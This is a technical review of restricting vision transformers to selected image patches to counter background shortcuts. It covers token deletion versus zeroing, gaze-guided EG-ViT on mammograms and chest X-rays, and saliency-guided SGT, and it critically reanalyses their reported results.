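# Restricting vision transformers to selected image regions: effects on background shortcuts, generalisation and attention maps

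## Vision transformers, background shortcuts and ways to remove a patch

A vision transformer is a neural network that processes an image as a set of small square patches. Any patch can influence how the network processes any other, from the first layer to the last. This helps the network relate distant parts of an object, but it also lets the object's surroundings affect the prediction, and a classifier can end up recognising the surroundings instead of the object. One remedy is to restrict which patches the classifier receives. Some designs take the region of interest from a person, for instance from where a radiologist looked on an X-ray. Others take it from a second network or learn it together with the classification. How well any of these designs can work depends partly on what removing a patch means inside the network.

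### From pixels to a prediction

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design that most later work builds on. The network divides a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, for example, into 14 rows of 14 patches, 196 in all, each 16 by 16 pixels. A patch holds 768 numbers (16 × 16 pixels in three colour channels), which the network multiplies by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed length, the patch embedding. In the base-sized model this vector also has 768 entries, by coincidence, and in the large model it has 1,024.

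A patch embedding does not record where the patch lay in the image, so the network adds a position embedding to it, a learned vector for each of the 196 places in the grid. Before training, these vectors hold no information about rows and columns, so the network has to learn from data which patches are neighbours. The sum of the two embeddings is the patch token, which represents one patch inside the transformer. Alongside the 196 patch tokens, the network processes a class token, which starts as the same learned vector for every image, gathers information from the patches as it passes through the layers, and is usually used to make the prediction.

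The gathering happens through self-attention, an operation that goes back to *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that proposed the transformer for machine translation. Three learned matrices turn each of the 197 tokens into three vectors: a query, a key and a value. With all the queries stacked in a matrix Q, the keys in K and the values in V, the operation is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

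where d_k is the length of a key vector. For a single token it runs as follows. The layer takes the dot product of the token's query with every key, its own included, which gives 197 scores. It divides them by the square root of d_k, since long vectors would otherwise produce very large scores. Softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the resulting weights are positive and sum to 1. The output is the sum of the 197 value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. The base model has 12 layers, and each layer runs 12 of these operations ("heads") side by side. After one layer, any token may already contain something from every corner of the image.

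Each layer adds its result to what was there before. If z is the set of tokens that enters a layer, the layer computes

$$z'=\text{MSA}(\text{LN}(z))+z,\qquad z_{\text{next}}=\text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'))+z'$$

MSA is the multi-headed self-attention just described, MLP is a small network that processes each token separately, and LN is layer normalisation, which brings each token's vector to a standard scale. The terms "+ z" and "+ z′" are the ordinary residual connections found in every layer of every vision transformer. Some masking designs also add a separate, much longer path from the input to the last layer. The ordinary connections let a patch token keep its own content while attention adds content from other patches. At the end of a 12-layer network, the token at the position of a bird's wing contains the wing plus everything attention has added, including background.

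A final linear layer converts the class token into one score per class. Some classifiers use the average of the patch tokens as well, or instead.

### Pre-training and fine-tuning

Vision transformers need a lot of training data because little about images is built into them. Convolutional networks slide small filters across the image, which builds in the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that transformers trained on ImageNet (about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes) without strong regularisation were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. With 14 to 300 million training images, the transformers were more accurate. In practice, researchers therefore fine-tune a network that has already been trained on a large collection: they replace its final layer with a new one for the classes of interest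 and continue training on the smaller dataset. A variant that needs less computation freezes the old weights and trains only the new layer.

Vision transformers can also be pre-trained without labels. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) used two copies of the same network, a student and a teacher, which receive different crops of the same picture. The student is trained to reproduce the output that the teacher computes from its class token. A second objective hides some patches from the student only and trains it to match the teacher's output at those positions. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's past weights. The training set contained 142 million images, selected automatically from 1.2 billion for their similarity to curated collections. The largest model has 1.1 billion parameters, and Oquab and colleagues distilled it into smaller ones whose features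 work well even when frozen. Several of the masking experiments start from these models. DINOv2's pre-training therefore already includes incomplete images, though with a placeholder token where each hidden patch was.

### Background shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. In its best-known example, the cows in the training photographs mostly stand on grass, so a network can find cows by detecting grass, but this rule fails when a cow is on a beach.

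An ordinary test set cannot expose such a rule because it comes from the same source as the training data. Its cows also stand on grass, so a grass detector scores about as well as a cow detector. Only a test with out-of-distribution backgrounds, meaning backgrounds that did not accompany the object's class in training, can distinguish the two. Larger datasets do not solve the problem, according to Geirhos and colleagues, because they have systematic biases too.

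### Tests with changed backgrounds

Much of the evidence on masking comes from a handful of datasets, and they do not all measure the same thing.

Two of the datasets use the same bird photographs. The Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset, or CUB, contains photographs of 200 species, 5,994 for training and 5,794 for testing, with an outline of each bird. To make the Waterbirds dataset, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut the birds out along these outlines and pasted them onto photographs of water (lakes and oceans) or land (forests). They grouped the 200 species into two classes, waterbird and landbird. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. In the test set, each class is split evenly between the two backgrounds. *Discover and Cure* (2023) lists the training images by group: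 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land.

The usual measure here is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the hardest combination of class and background. Sagawa and colleagues showed that a high average can hide poor accuracy in one group. Their ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, reached 97.3% on average but 60.0% in its worst group. They weight the average by each group's share of the training data, so a 40% error rate in a group with 1% of the training images lowers the average by only 0.4 points. Sagawa and colleagues take whichever group has the lowest accuracy as the worst, whereas Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025), in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, pick the group beforehand from the training statistics, for instance waterbirds on land.

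Waterbirds also has wrong labels. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) attributes an oddity in its results to the known mislabelling of three landbird species as waterbirds. Differences of a point or two between methods that already score above 95% therefore probably deserve little weight.

In early results on Waterbirds, transformers' resistance to background shortcuts appeared to depend on their pre-training. Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, fine-tuned a base-sized transformer pre-trained on the larger ImageNet-21k and measured a worst-group accuracy of 89.3%, against 80.5% for the best convolutional network with the same pre-training data. A transformer with the same architecture, pre-trained only on the 1.3 million images of ordinary ImageNet, reached 44.6%,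 well below the 60 to 65% of its convolutional counterparts. The two transformers' training recipes also differed in data augmentation, so dataset size may not explain the whole drop. By 2025, a plain fine-tuned DINOv2 model reached 95.8% in the comparison by Aniraj and colleagues, ahead of the specialised methods that earlier work had designed against shortcuts. A masking method therefore has little room to improve on the baseline on Waterbirds.

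The 200-species version of the test is harder because many of the species look nearly alike, so a small distraction can change the prediction. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023), in *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*, trained classifiers on the original CUB photographs and tested them on the Waterbirds images with the species labels kept. This time the training data had no artificially added correlation, so anything the network learned about backgrounds came from the habitats in which people photographed the birds, which the test images replace.

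*MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022) uses whole photographs instead of cutting and pasting. It sorts photographs of each object in Visual Genome, an annotated collection, by what else is visible, which gives 12,868 sets such as "cat with sink" or "dog with bench". In one experiment, the test images always showed dogs with shelves, and only the dog images in the training data varied. The other class was cats on sofas and beds. A model trained in the ordinary way classified 84.4% of the test dogs correctly when the training dogs came with cabinets and beds, 35.7% when they came with benches and bikes, and 24.0% when they came with boats and surfboards.

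Later work, including *HSFM* (2026), mostly uses a fixed split from *Discover and Cure*. The training images show 231 cats with sofas, 380 cats with beds, 145 dogs with benches and 367 dogs with bikes. The test images show 201 cats and 259 dogs, all with shelves. The dogs are the difficult group because a shelf suggests an indoor scene, and the indoor animals in the training images are cats. The test set is so small that misclassifying one more dog lowers the accuracy on dogs by about 0.4 percentage points.

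ImageNet-9 measures reliance on the background more directly. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), with 450 test images each, and recombined objects and backgrounds. Mixed-Same puts each object on a background from another image of its own class, while Mixed-Rand uses a background from a random class. The background gap (BG-GAP) is the accuracy on Mixed-Same minus the accuracy on Mixed-Rand. Both variants contain the same traces of cutting and pasting, so the effects of these traces largely cancel out in the difference. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand, a gap of 6.0 points, and the gaps of all their ImageNet-trained networks were between 6 and 14 points. The gap should be read alongside the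 accuracies, since a classifier that guesses at random has a gap of zero.

Xiao and colleagues also found that networks trained only on backgrounds classified the original images with 40 to 50% accuracy, where chance is 11%. For about 35% of the test images, their standard networks needed the background to get the answer right. The background is therefore useful evidence, and masking it out can lower accuracy when the usual surroundings are present. Better pre-training nearly solves the problem of background shortcuts on Waterbirds, but not on this dataset. Aniraj and colleagues measured a gap of 6.0 points for a base-sized DINOv2 model, larger than for a comparable transformer trained only on ImageNet.

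The medical test uses SIIM-ACR, a collection of chest X-rays for detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung with air between the lung and the chest wall. *Weakly-Supervised Segmentation for Disease Localization in Chest X-Ray Images* (2020) reports 12,047 frontal images, of which 2,669 are positive, with pixel-level outlines of the affected regions. The shortcut, which *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) also describes, is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to let the air out. A classifier that detects drains finds patients who have already been treated and misses the untreated ones, for whom a diagnosis would matter most. More recently, *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) uses the dataset to study this shortcut, building training data in which 75% of the positive cases contain a drain.

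Papers usually report SIIM-ACR results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive image scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one (50% is chance). In the comparison by Aniraj and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-50 has an AUC of 90.9% overall and 45.5% in the worst group. Masking is harder on this dataset than on the animal pictures because the drain lies in the chest, sometimes close to the collapsed lung, and no simple outline of "the object" excludes it.

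### Three ways to remove a patch

Suppose a mask marks 100 of the 196 patches as background. A hard mask keeps or drops each patch entirely, while a soft mask gives each a weight between 0 and 1. Early masking happens before the classifier processes the image, whereas late masking discards features at background positions afterwards. There are three common ways to apply a hard mask early.

The simplest way to remove a patch is to blank its pixels, for example by painting them black. The model still embeds the patch, adds its position embedding and processes it as a token, so the black square can still affect the model's output.

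A second way to remove a patch is to set its embedding to zero. This erases the patch's content, but its token still takes part in softmax. For example, a token might have attention scores of 2 and 1 for two visible patches and 0 for each of two patches with zeroed embeddings. Raising e to these powers gives 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, which sum to 12.11. Dividing each value by the sum gives the middle column of the table.

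| Token | Score | Weight with zeroed tokens | Weight after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch 1 | 2 | 61% | 73% |
| Visible patch 2 | 1 | 22% | 27% |
| Zeroed patch 1 | 0 | 8% | – |
| Zeroed patch 2 | 0 | 8% | – |

The two empty tokens together receive about 17% of the attention, because softmax gives a score of zero a positive weight, smaller than for a score of 1 and larger than for a score of −1. If the value vectors of the empty tokens are also zero, that share adds nothing to the output, which shrinks to about 83% of what it would be without them. The share grows as more patches are zeroed. With 150 patches zeroed and a score of 1 for each of the 47 remaining tokens, the empty tokens receive 54% of the attention.

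In real networks, layer normalisation turns a zero vector into a learned offset, which is generally not zero. If the patch is zeroed before the position embedding is added, the token also keeps its position information. The zeroed token still attends to the visible patches, and the residual connection adds their content to it, so from the second layer on it is an ordinary token again. A hard zero mask at the input still keeps the background's content out, but the resulting computation differs from anything in the network's training.

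This problem is worse for soft masks. An embedding multiplied by 0.1 keeps its direction, and layer normalisation restores its length before the first attention operation, so the patch can enter that operation almost at full strength. Only a position embedding added after the multiplication changes this.

The third way is to delete the patch's token. In the procedure described by Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, the model cuts the image into patches, adds the position embeddings, drops the tokens of the unwanted patches and processes the rest. The remaining tokens keep their original position embeddings, and nothing else has to change because self-attention works on sets of any size. In the example, the weights become 73% and 27%.

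The same result is possible with all tokens in place. Aniraj and colleagues add a matrix M to the attention scores before softmax, with minus infinity wherever either of the two tokens is masked and 0 elsewhere:

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{D}}+M\right)V$$

Since e to the power of minus infinity is 0, a masked token gets an attention weight of exactly 0, and the weights of the other tokens sum to 1. Taken literally, the rule leaves a masked token with no valid scores of its own, so its softmax is undefined. It is enough to stop the kept tokens from attending to the masked ones, because the masked tokens' outputs then don't affect the kept tokens. Masking is equivalent to deleting the tokens under two conditions. The mask has to apply in every layer, because residual connections carry a masked token's patch information forward, and any unmasked layer would let the kept tokens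 attend to it. If the classifier averages patch tokens at the end, it also has to leave out the masked ones.

Deleting the background tokens removes the background's content completely, but the positions of the remaining tokens still reveal the outline of the mask, which can sometimes indicate the class.

### Why transformers tolerate missing patches

A convolutional network cannot delete a patch, because its filters slide across a complete grid of pixels. Something has to fill the hole, and the edges of the filling create a visual pattern. Jain and colleagues blacked out random patches for a ResNet-50 and found that its predictions shifted towards unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Once a quarter of the image was gone, most predictions had little to do with the original picture. A small vision transformer with deleted tokens mostly kept its prediction or moved to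 a related class. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports the same contrast.

*Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) gave the first large demonstration that vision transformers tolerate missing patches. It removed patches from the ImageNet validation images and measured how often networks still classified them correctly. With a random half of the patches removed, a small transformer called DeiT-S was right 70% of the time, and a ResNet-50 of nearly the same size 0.1%. With 90% removed, the larger DeiT-B was right 37% of the time. In the deeper layers, attention concentrated on the remaining patches. The transformers reached these accuracies even though Naseer and colleagues used the crudest of the three removal methods, setting pixels to zero instead of deleting tokens.

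Part of that difference may come from training, since DeiT transformers learn from heavily altered images, as Naseer and colleagues note. Jain and colleagues' later experiments are better evidence about architecture, because both of their networks were trained with only random crops and flips, and the transformer was still far more stable. In the transformer, deleting patches also worked better than blacking them out, although blacking them out did much less damage than in the ResNet. Retraining with half of the patches missing narrowed the difference between the architectures, because the ResNet then changed its predictions much less often while the transformer behaved much as before. Masking designs normally train with their masks on, so they benefit less from the transformer's tolerance of missing patches than from being able to delete patches exactly.

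A model that tolerates missing patches can still depend on the background. The occlusion experiments removed information without adding a misleading background. The 44.6% that Ghosal and colleagues measured on Waterbirds came from a DeiT model, the same family that does so well with half an image.

### Heat maps and faithfulness

Many masking papers also claim better explanations, often illustrated with Grad-CAM. This method sums the feature maps of a chosen layer, weighted by the gradients of a class score, to produce a coarse heat map of the regions that influenced the prediction.

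A map is faithful if it marks the regions the prediction depended on. A map that neatly covers the bird can look convincing and still be unfaithful, if a different background would have changed the prediction.

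## Masking X-rays with radiologists' gaze

An eye tracker can record where a radiologist looks while reading an X-ray, which shows roughly which regions matter for the diagnosis without anyone having to outline them. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Eye-gaze-guided Vision Transformer for Rectifying Shortcut Learning*, turned these recordings into hard masks for a small vision transformer. Their model, EG-ViT, keeps the quarter of patches that the radiologist looked at most. They wanted it to learn from suspicious tissue instead of shortcuts such as the hospital-specific metal tokens in the corners of some X-rays, which an earlier pneumonia detector had learned to use.

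### From gaze points to 49 patches

*Rectify ViT Shortcut Learning by Visual Saliency* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a second paper from the same group, describes the gaze-recording system. The eye tracker sits below the monitor, and the radiologist can zoom, move the image and change its contrast as in ordinary work. The software stores the image's position and magnification at each moment, so it can convert every gaze point from screen coordinates to image coordinates.

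Eyes move in quick jumps (saccades) and rest briefly in between. The preprocessing for EG-ViT keeps only the resting points, or fixations. A Gaussian filter spreads each fixation into a smooth spot, and the spots add up to a heat map. Shrinking the heat map to 14 by 14 values gives one value per patch.

Ma and colleagues compared two ways of turning these 196 values into a binary mask. The "separated" mask sets the 49 highest values to 1, wherever they are in the image, and the rest to 0. The "gathered" mask is a block of 7 by 7 patches centred on the highest value. Both keep 49 patches regardless of how large the suspicious region is, and even if there isn't one.

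The model then applies the mask to the patch embeddings:

$$\tilde{z}_0=\left[\,z_0^{0}\,;\; z_0^{1:N}\odot \text{mask}\,\right]$$

Here z with superscript 0 is the class token, which the mask does not change, and z with superscript 1:N is the N = 196 patch embeddings. The symbol ⊙ multiplies each patch's vector by its mask value, leaving 49 vectors unchanged and setting 147 to zero. Taken literally, this is the zeroing method, with the 147 empty tokens still taking part in softmax. But Ma and colleagues also write that the mask reduces computation, which would only be true if the model deleted the tokens. Either version keeps the background's content out of the first layer, but an added residual path brings the embeddings of all 196 patches back just before the last layer.

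EG-ViT adds no parameters to an ordinary vision transformer, so it can start from the weights of one pre-trained on ImageNet. It and its baseline, the small transformer (ViT-S), each have 22 million parameters.

### Results on mammograms and chest X-rays

The first dataset, INbreast, has 410 mammograms: 302 normal, 37 with benign masses and 71 with malignant ones. One radiologist with ten years' experience read them all while an eye tracker recorded the radiologist's gaze. The mammograms measure about 3,000 by 4,000 pixels, so Ma and colleagues cut out squares of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and shrank them to 224 by 224. This gave 302 normal samples, 40 benign and 74 malignant, of which they used about 80% for training. To balance the classes, they cropped each benign training mass eight times and each malignant one four times, at varying positions.

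The second dataset is a subset of SIIM-ACR with 1,170 chest X-rays, 268 of which show a pneumothorax. Another group had already recorded three radiologists' gaze on these images.

The table gives results for the plain transformer and four masks. Two of the masks are controls, made from the network's own Grad-CAM maps instead of a radiologist's gaze.

| Mask | INbreast accuracy | INbreast AUC | SIIM-ACR accuracy | SIIM-ACR AUC |
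|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain ViT-S) | 83.13% | 85.36% | 81.20% | 74.46% |
| Grad-CAM, gathered | 83.13% | 90.36% | 82.00% | 57.71% |
| Grad-CAM, separated | 83.13% | 89.65% | 82.40% | 64.18% |
| Gaze, gathered | 79.52% | 88.89% | 84.00% | 65.90% |
| Gaze, separated (EG-ViT) | 92.77% | 94.16% | 85.60% | 74.10% |

On INbreast, the separated gaze mask raised accuracy by 9.6 percentage points. The INbreast accuracies in the table all fit a test set of 83 images, so EG-ViT classified 77 images correctly and the plain transformer 69. A classifier that labelled every image normal would get about 60 right. A ResNet-50 without gaze data got 76 right (91.57%), so the gaze mask brought a weak transformer up to the level of a standard convolutional network.

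The gathered gaze mask did worse than no mask, with 66 correct. Ma and colleagues suggest that the radiologist's gaze was often spread out, so a single block missed other places the radiologist had examined.

On SIIM-ACR, accuracy rose by 4.4 points while AUC fell slightly. This can happen because accuracy, unlike AUC, depends on the threshold for classifying an X-ray as pneumothorax. About 77% of these X-rays are negative, so a model can gain accuracy by producing fewer false positives without getting better at distinguishing positive from negative X-rays. The AUC result is no evidence that EG-ViT got better at distinguishing them. The base-sized transformer, with four times as many parameters and no gaze data, reached an accuracy of 86.00% and an AUC of 86.67%.

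*Gaze-directed Vision GNN for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Medical Image* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports results even less favourable to EG-ViT. On SIIM-ACR, it lists a plain vision transformer with an accuracy of 83.60% and an AUC of 84.16%, against 85.60% and 75.30% for EG-ViT. Using gaze therefore gives a smaller accuracy gain of two points and lowers the AUC by almost nine. The paper also lists ResNets at 83 to 84% accuracy, where Ma and colleagues reported 69 to 72%. Those lower scores are consistent with a test set of 120 images, whereas the transformers' scores are consistent with one of 250. The ResNets in the original comparison may therefore not have been tested on the same images, and EG-ViT's lead of about 14 points over them is probably not real.

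Neither dataset had a test with changed backgrounds. Ma and colleagues also did not report separate SIIM-ACR results for patients with and without a chest drain, the known shortcut in this dataset. The accuracies alone cannot show whether the model relied less on the background.

### A stronger baseline from the same group

Ma and colleagues trained the plain small transformer on INbreast again for their second paper, which replaces recorded gaze with a saliency model's predictions. This time it reached 91.57% accuracy (76 of 83 images), which removes most of EG-ViT's advantage.

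| Model | Correct of 83, first paper | Correct of 83, second paper |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 70 | 73 |
| ResNet-50 | 76 | 74 |
| ViT-S, no mask | 69 | 76 |
| ViT-B, no mask | 73 | 75 |
| ViT-S with gaze mask | 77 | 78 |

In the first experiment, the group divided the cropped samples into training and test sets, while in the second it divided the mammograms before cropping them. The first method can put one mass from a mammogram in the training set and another in the test set, but this can't matter much, since the 114 mass samples came from 108 mammograms. Training lasted 70 epochs (passes through the training data) in the first experiment and 60 in the second, with slightly different warm-up periods. Both experiments used the same initial learning rate, batch size, pre-training data and number of training crops in each class.

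None of these differences obviously explains why the plain transformer classified seven more images correctly. It may have had an unlucky split or training run the first time. Neither paper reports repeated runs, and with 83 test images, an accuracy of 83% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

The second paper also includes a control that the first lacks, a mask that keeps patches at random positions. With this mask, the model classified 75 images correctly (90.36%), compared with 76 with no mask and 78 with the gaze mask. This is the order one would expect if gaze helped, but the best and worst results differ by only three images.

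### Crops and gaze as clues to the diagnosis

The way the INbreast samples were cropped may have made the task easier. Each test crop of a benign or malignant case is centred on the mass, while each normal crop comes from a random place in the mammogram, so it is more likely to include the edge of the breast or the black area outside it. A classifier could learn to label crops with a visible edge as normal without recognising a mass. In Ma and colleagues' examples, the plain transformer's heat maps light up along the background edge, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

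The cropping is the same for the masked and unmasked models, so it does not by itself favour EG-ViT. But it makes the scores hard to transfer to a clinic, where nobody knows in advance where to centre the crop. Sliding a window across every test mammogram, whatever its class, would remove the difference.

Gaze may also reveal the diagnosis more directly. A radiologist who finds a mass tends to keep looking at it, while one who finds nothing may look around more evenly. The separated mask would then be compact when the radiologist finds a mass and scattered otherwise, and a transformer could detect this from the positions of the remaining patches. The gathered mask is always the same square shape, so it reveals less about the diagnosis. Its poor score on INbreast is compatible with both this explanation and the one Ma and colleagues give.

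Beckmann and Risse (2026), in *FixationFormer*, tested how well gaze alone predicts the diagnosis. They trained a transformer on the position, start time and duration of each fixation, without the image. One of their datasets, EGD-CXR, has about 1,000 chest X-rays divided equally between normal, pneumonia and congestive heart failure. The gaze-only model classified 60.0% of its test cases correctly, compared with 33% for guessing. It was also well above chance on REFLACX, which has about 2,600 chest X-rays. On SIIM-ACR, however, it always predicted "no pneumothorax". The problem therefore depends on the dataset, and nobody appears to have run the same test on INbreast.

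All this matters only if EG-ViT received gaze masks during testing, and Ma and colleagues do not state whether it did. It probably did not, because Wu and colleagues class it among the methods that use gaze only in training. Ma and colleagues also state in their second paper that the saliency-based model needs its maps in training but not in testing.

In that case the masks could not have leaked the diagnosis of a test image, and the method would be practical, since a hospital would not need to track a radiologist's eyes for every new patient. But the model would see the entire image at test time, including the background. Wu and colleagues object that a network guided only in training may still rely on shortcuts in new images.

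### The visual check

For more direct evidence on shortcuts, Ma and colleagues visually compared Grad-CAM maps from EG-ViT and the plain transformer on INbreast. They judged EG-ViT's map significantly better in 264 of 410 cases (64%). In 151 of these, the highlighted area moved from an irrelevant region to a relevant one, and in the other 113 the map emphasised the relevant region more strongly. They do not report how many of the remaining 146 cases were worse.

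The 410 cases are the whole dataset, so most of the maps show images on which the models were trained. Ma and colleagues do not say whether the person judging the maps knew which model produced each one. The check could show only that the maps looked more plausible to a reader, because nobody altered the highlighted regions to see whether the predictions changed.

In the second paper, the group judged that 50.0% of the plain small transformer's maps on INbreast showed a shortcut, compared with 37.5% with gaze masks and 54.1% with random masks. Gaze masks changed the accuracy considerably less, from 76 correct to 78.

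### Later tests with more data

The journal version, *Eye-Gaze-Guided Vision Transformer for Rectifying Shortcut Learning* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), keeps the gaze mask and the added residual path, and again evaluates them on two medical datasets. Other groups ran larger tests, but most of these groups no longer remove patches.

Beckmann and Risse turn each fixation into an extra token, and the image tokens attend to these gaze tokens. The model keeps the whole image, but it needs a gaze recording for every X-ray it classifies. They trained each version five times. In the better of their two designs, adding gaze raised accuracy from 81.5% to 84.1% on EGD-CXR and from 64.9% to 70.1% on REFLACX. On SIIM-ACR it lowered accuracy from 86.3% to 85.0%, while their other design reached 86.4%, about the same as the image-only model.

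The image-only model was already slightly ahead of EG-ViT's 85.6% on SIIM-ACR. Beckmann and Risse had pre-trained it on MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest X-rays with written reports. When they started from ImageNet weights instead, it scored 79.2% on SIIM-ACR, the same as always answering "no pneumothorax", and gaze raised this to 82.8%. On EGD-CXR, gaze added 8.4 points with ImageNet weights and 2.6 with MIMIC-CXR pre-training. Gaze seems to help most when pre-training is weak, as it was when EG-ViT was tested.

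Their experiments also show that scores on these small datasets are easily inflated. GazeGNN, a rival network that combines gaze and image features in a graph, had a published accuracy of 83.18% on EGD-CXR. Beckmann and Risse got 82.94% when they chose the training epoch with the best test score, as in the original experiment. When they chose the epoch using separate validation images, the average fell to 71.02%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points between runs. Ma and colleagues describe only a training set and a test set for EG-ViT. If they also chose the epoch by its test score, their results would be inflated too.

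For natural images, *Human Gaze Improves Vision Transformers by Token Masking* applies gaze masks to pre-trained transformers at test time. It reports that the models need fewer tokens and that, in certain configurations, they might be more accurate than when they use the whole image. At a larger scale, *Seeing through experts' eyes* presents Gaze-X, an image and text model that learns radiologists' viewing patterns during pre-training. Its developers used more than 30,000 key frames from five radiologists.

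In *GazeRIB*, the closest thing to a large test of EG-ViT's idea, Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) masked images in training but not in testing. Their gaze recordings came from five radiologists and three residents, who had each read the same 80 chest X-rays up to nine times. They darkened the unviewed parts of each image, which gave 5,685 masked versions, and trained seven kinds of network on them. They then froze each network and trained a new final classifier on the 80 complete images. The task was to grade lung disease from 0 to 3 on a separate set of 2,897 X-rays, a fifth of which served for validation.

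With gaze from all eight readers, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall, averaged over the four grades) rose by an average of 7.5 points across the networks. Gaze from a single reader added 1.9 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. One reader's mask kept about 21% of the image. Readers often looked in different places, and two readers' masks overlapped on average in only 41% of the area they covered together. EG-ViT's INbreast masks all came from one radiologist.

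The gains came from the convolutional networks, whose F1 scores rose by 8 to 15 points, while the vision transformer's fell from 24.5% to 17.1%. This is weak evidence against gaze masks for transformers, because the transformer's baseline AUC was only 55.6%, hardly better than chance, and 80 source images are very few for such a model. Kittisut and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison varies both the masking and how much of each network was trained. They updated all the weights of the gaze-trained networks but only the final classifier of the baselines. Fully training a network on the unmasked images would have shown how much of the difference was due to gaze.

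They also tested the models, without further training, on two collections from other institutions. With masks from eight readers' gaze, the average AUC rose from 68.8% to 73.0% on one collection and from 67.4% to 68.2% on the other, but the second increase was not significant. The vision transformer's AUC stayed between 50% and 54% on both collections, with or without gaze masking.

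## Replacing gaze with predicted saliency

Recording a radiologist's gaze takes time, and most image collections don't include it. In their second paper, Ma and colleagues therefore used a network to predict where people would look and made the mask from that prediction. Their saliency-guided vision transformer (SGT) otherwise resembles EG-ViT, including the added residual path. They tested it again on INbreast and SIIM-ACR, and on two collections of ordinary pictures.

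### From a saliency map to a mask

The predictions come from EML-NET, a saliency model that estimates how strongly each part of an image attracts the eye. *EML-NET* (Jia and Bruce, 2018) combines two convolutional networks, one pre-trained to recognise objects and the other to recognise places. A small decoder merges feature maps from seven of their layers into one heat map. The model was trained on SALICON, a set of 10,000 photographs labelled by tracking people's computer mice instead of their eyes. SALICON's makers had shown that mouse tracking and eye tracking correlate, but for ordinary photographs SGT's masks are still predictions of mouse movements.

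For the medical images, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned EML-NET on the radiologists' recorded gaze. All 410 mammograms and 1,170 chest X-rays in these experiments already had recordings. The experiments therefore compare predicted gaze with real gaze, but they do not test the main benefit of predicting it, which would be training on the nearly 11,000 other SIIM-ACR X-rays that have no such recordings.

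SGT builds a hard mask from the saliency map the same way EG-ViT builds its separated mask, except that SGT keeps the 49, 64 or 81 patches with the highest values. It adds the position embeddings after masking, so the masked tokens keep their positions.

### A mask for half of training and none of testing

People tend to look at other people in a photograph, even when its label refers to the place. Ma and colleagues expected predicted saliency to have the same bias, so they applied the mask to only some training batches. For each batch, they drew a random number between 0 and 1 and applied the mask if the number was at least a set threshold. They used a threshold of 0.5, which masks about half of the batches.

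They tested five thresholds using the small model. On INbreast, a threshold of 0.5 gave the highest accuracy, 93.98%. A threshold of 0.2, which masks about 80% of the batches, gave 90.36%, a difference of three images out of 83. On FIGRIM, a collection of scene photographs, all five results were within 0.8 percentage points of each other.

SGT uses no mask at test time, so the training mask works more like data augmentation than like a filter. In the masked batches, all layers but the last must build their features from the salient patches, which trains the weights more on those patches. In the other batches and at test time, background patches influence the other patches from the first layer on.

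The training loss measures only how well the model predicts the correct class, so if the background helps with this in the unmasked batches, nothing penalises the network for using it. Even in the masked batches, the added residual path reintroduces background information. A trained SGT model could therefore ignore the background or depend on it heavily, and finding out which requires a separate test.

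### The proportion of shortcut learning

Ma and colleagues introduced a measure based on heat maps, the proportion of shortcut learning (PSL), but did not test SGT with changed backgrounds. For each test image, they drew a Grad-CAM map and judged by eye whether the highlighted region was significantly related to the image's category. If the model predicted "house" but the map highlighted the sky or the grass, they counted the image as a case of shortcut learning. The PSL is the share of images counted as such cases. As with the visual check of EG-ViT, they do not say whether the judging was blind.

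The table compares plain transformers of three sizes with SGT models of the same size. Each cell gives the plain transformer's figure first, then SGT's.

| Dataset | Size | Accuracy | PSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| INbreast | Small | 91.57% → 93.98% | 50.00% → 38.29% |
| INbreast | Base | 90.36% → 91.57% | 42.20% → 37.10% |
| INbreast | Large | 90.36% → 92.77% | 43.90% → 19.00% |
| SIIM-ACR | Small | 83.20% → 86.00% | 47.60% → 43.20% |
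| SIIM-ACR | Base | 85.20% → 86.80% | 51.60% → 42.00% |
| SIIM-ACR | Large | 86.80% → 85.60% | 58.80% → 45.60% |
| FIGRIM | Small | 95.13% → 94.81% | 43.40% → 35.06% |
| FIGRIM | Base | 94.97% → 95.28% | 39.47% → 35.85% |
| FIGRIM | Large | 95.60% → 95.13% | 55.50% → 48.90% |
| CAT2000 | Small | 85.47% → 86.87% | 30.13% → 23.13% |
| CAT2000 | Base | 86.33% → 87.40% | 26.07% → 14.20% |
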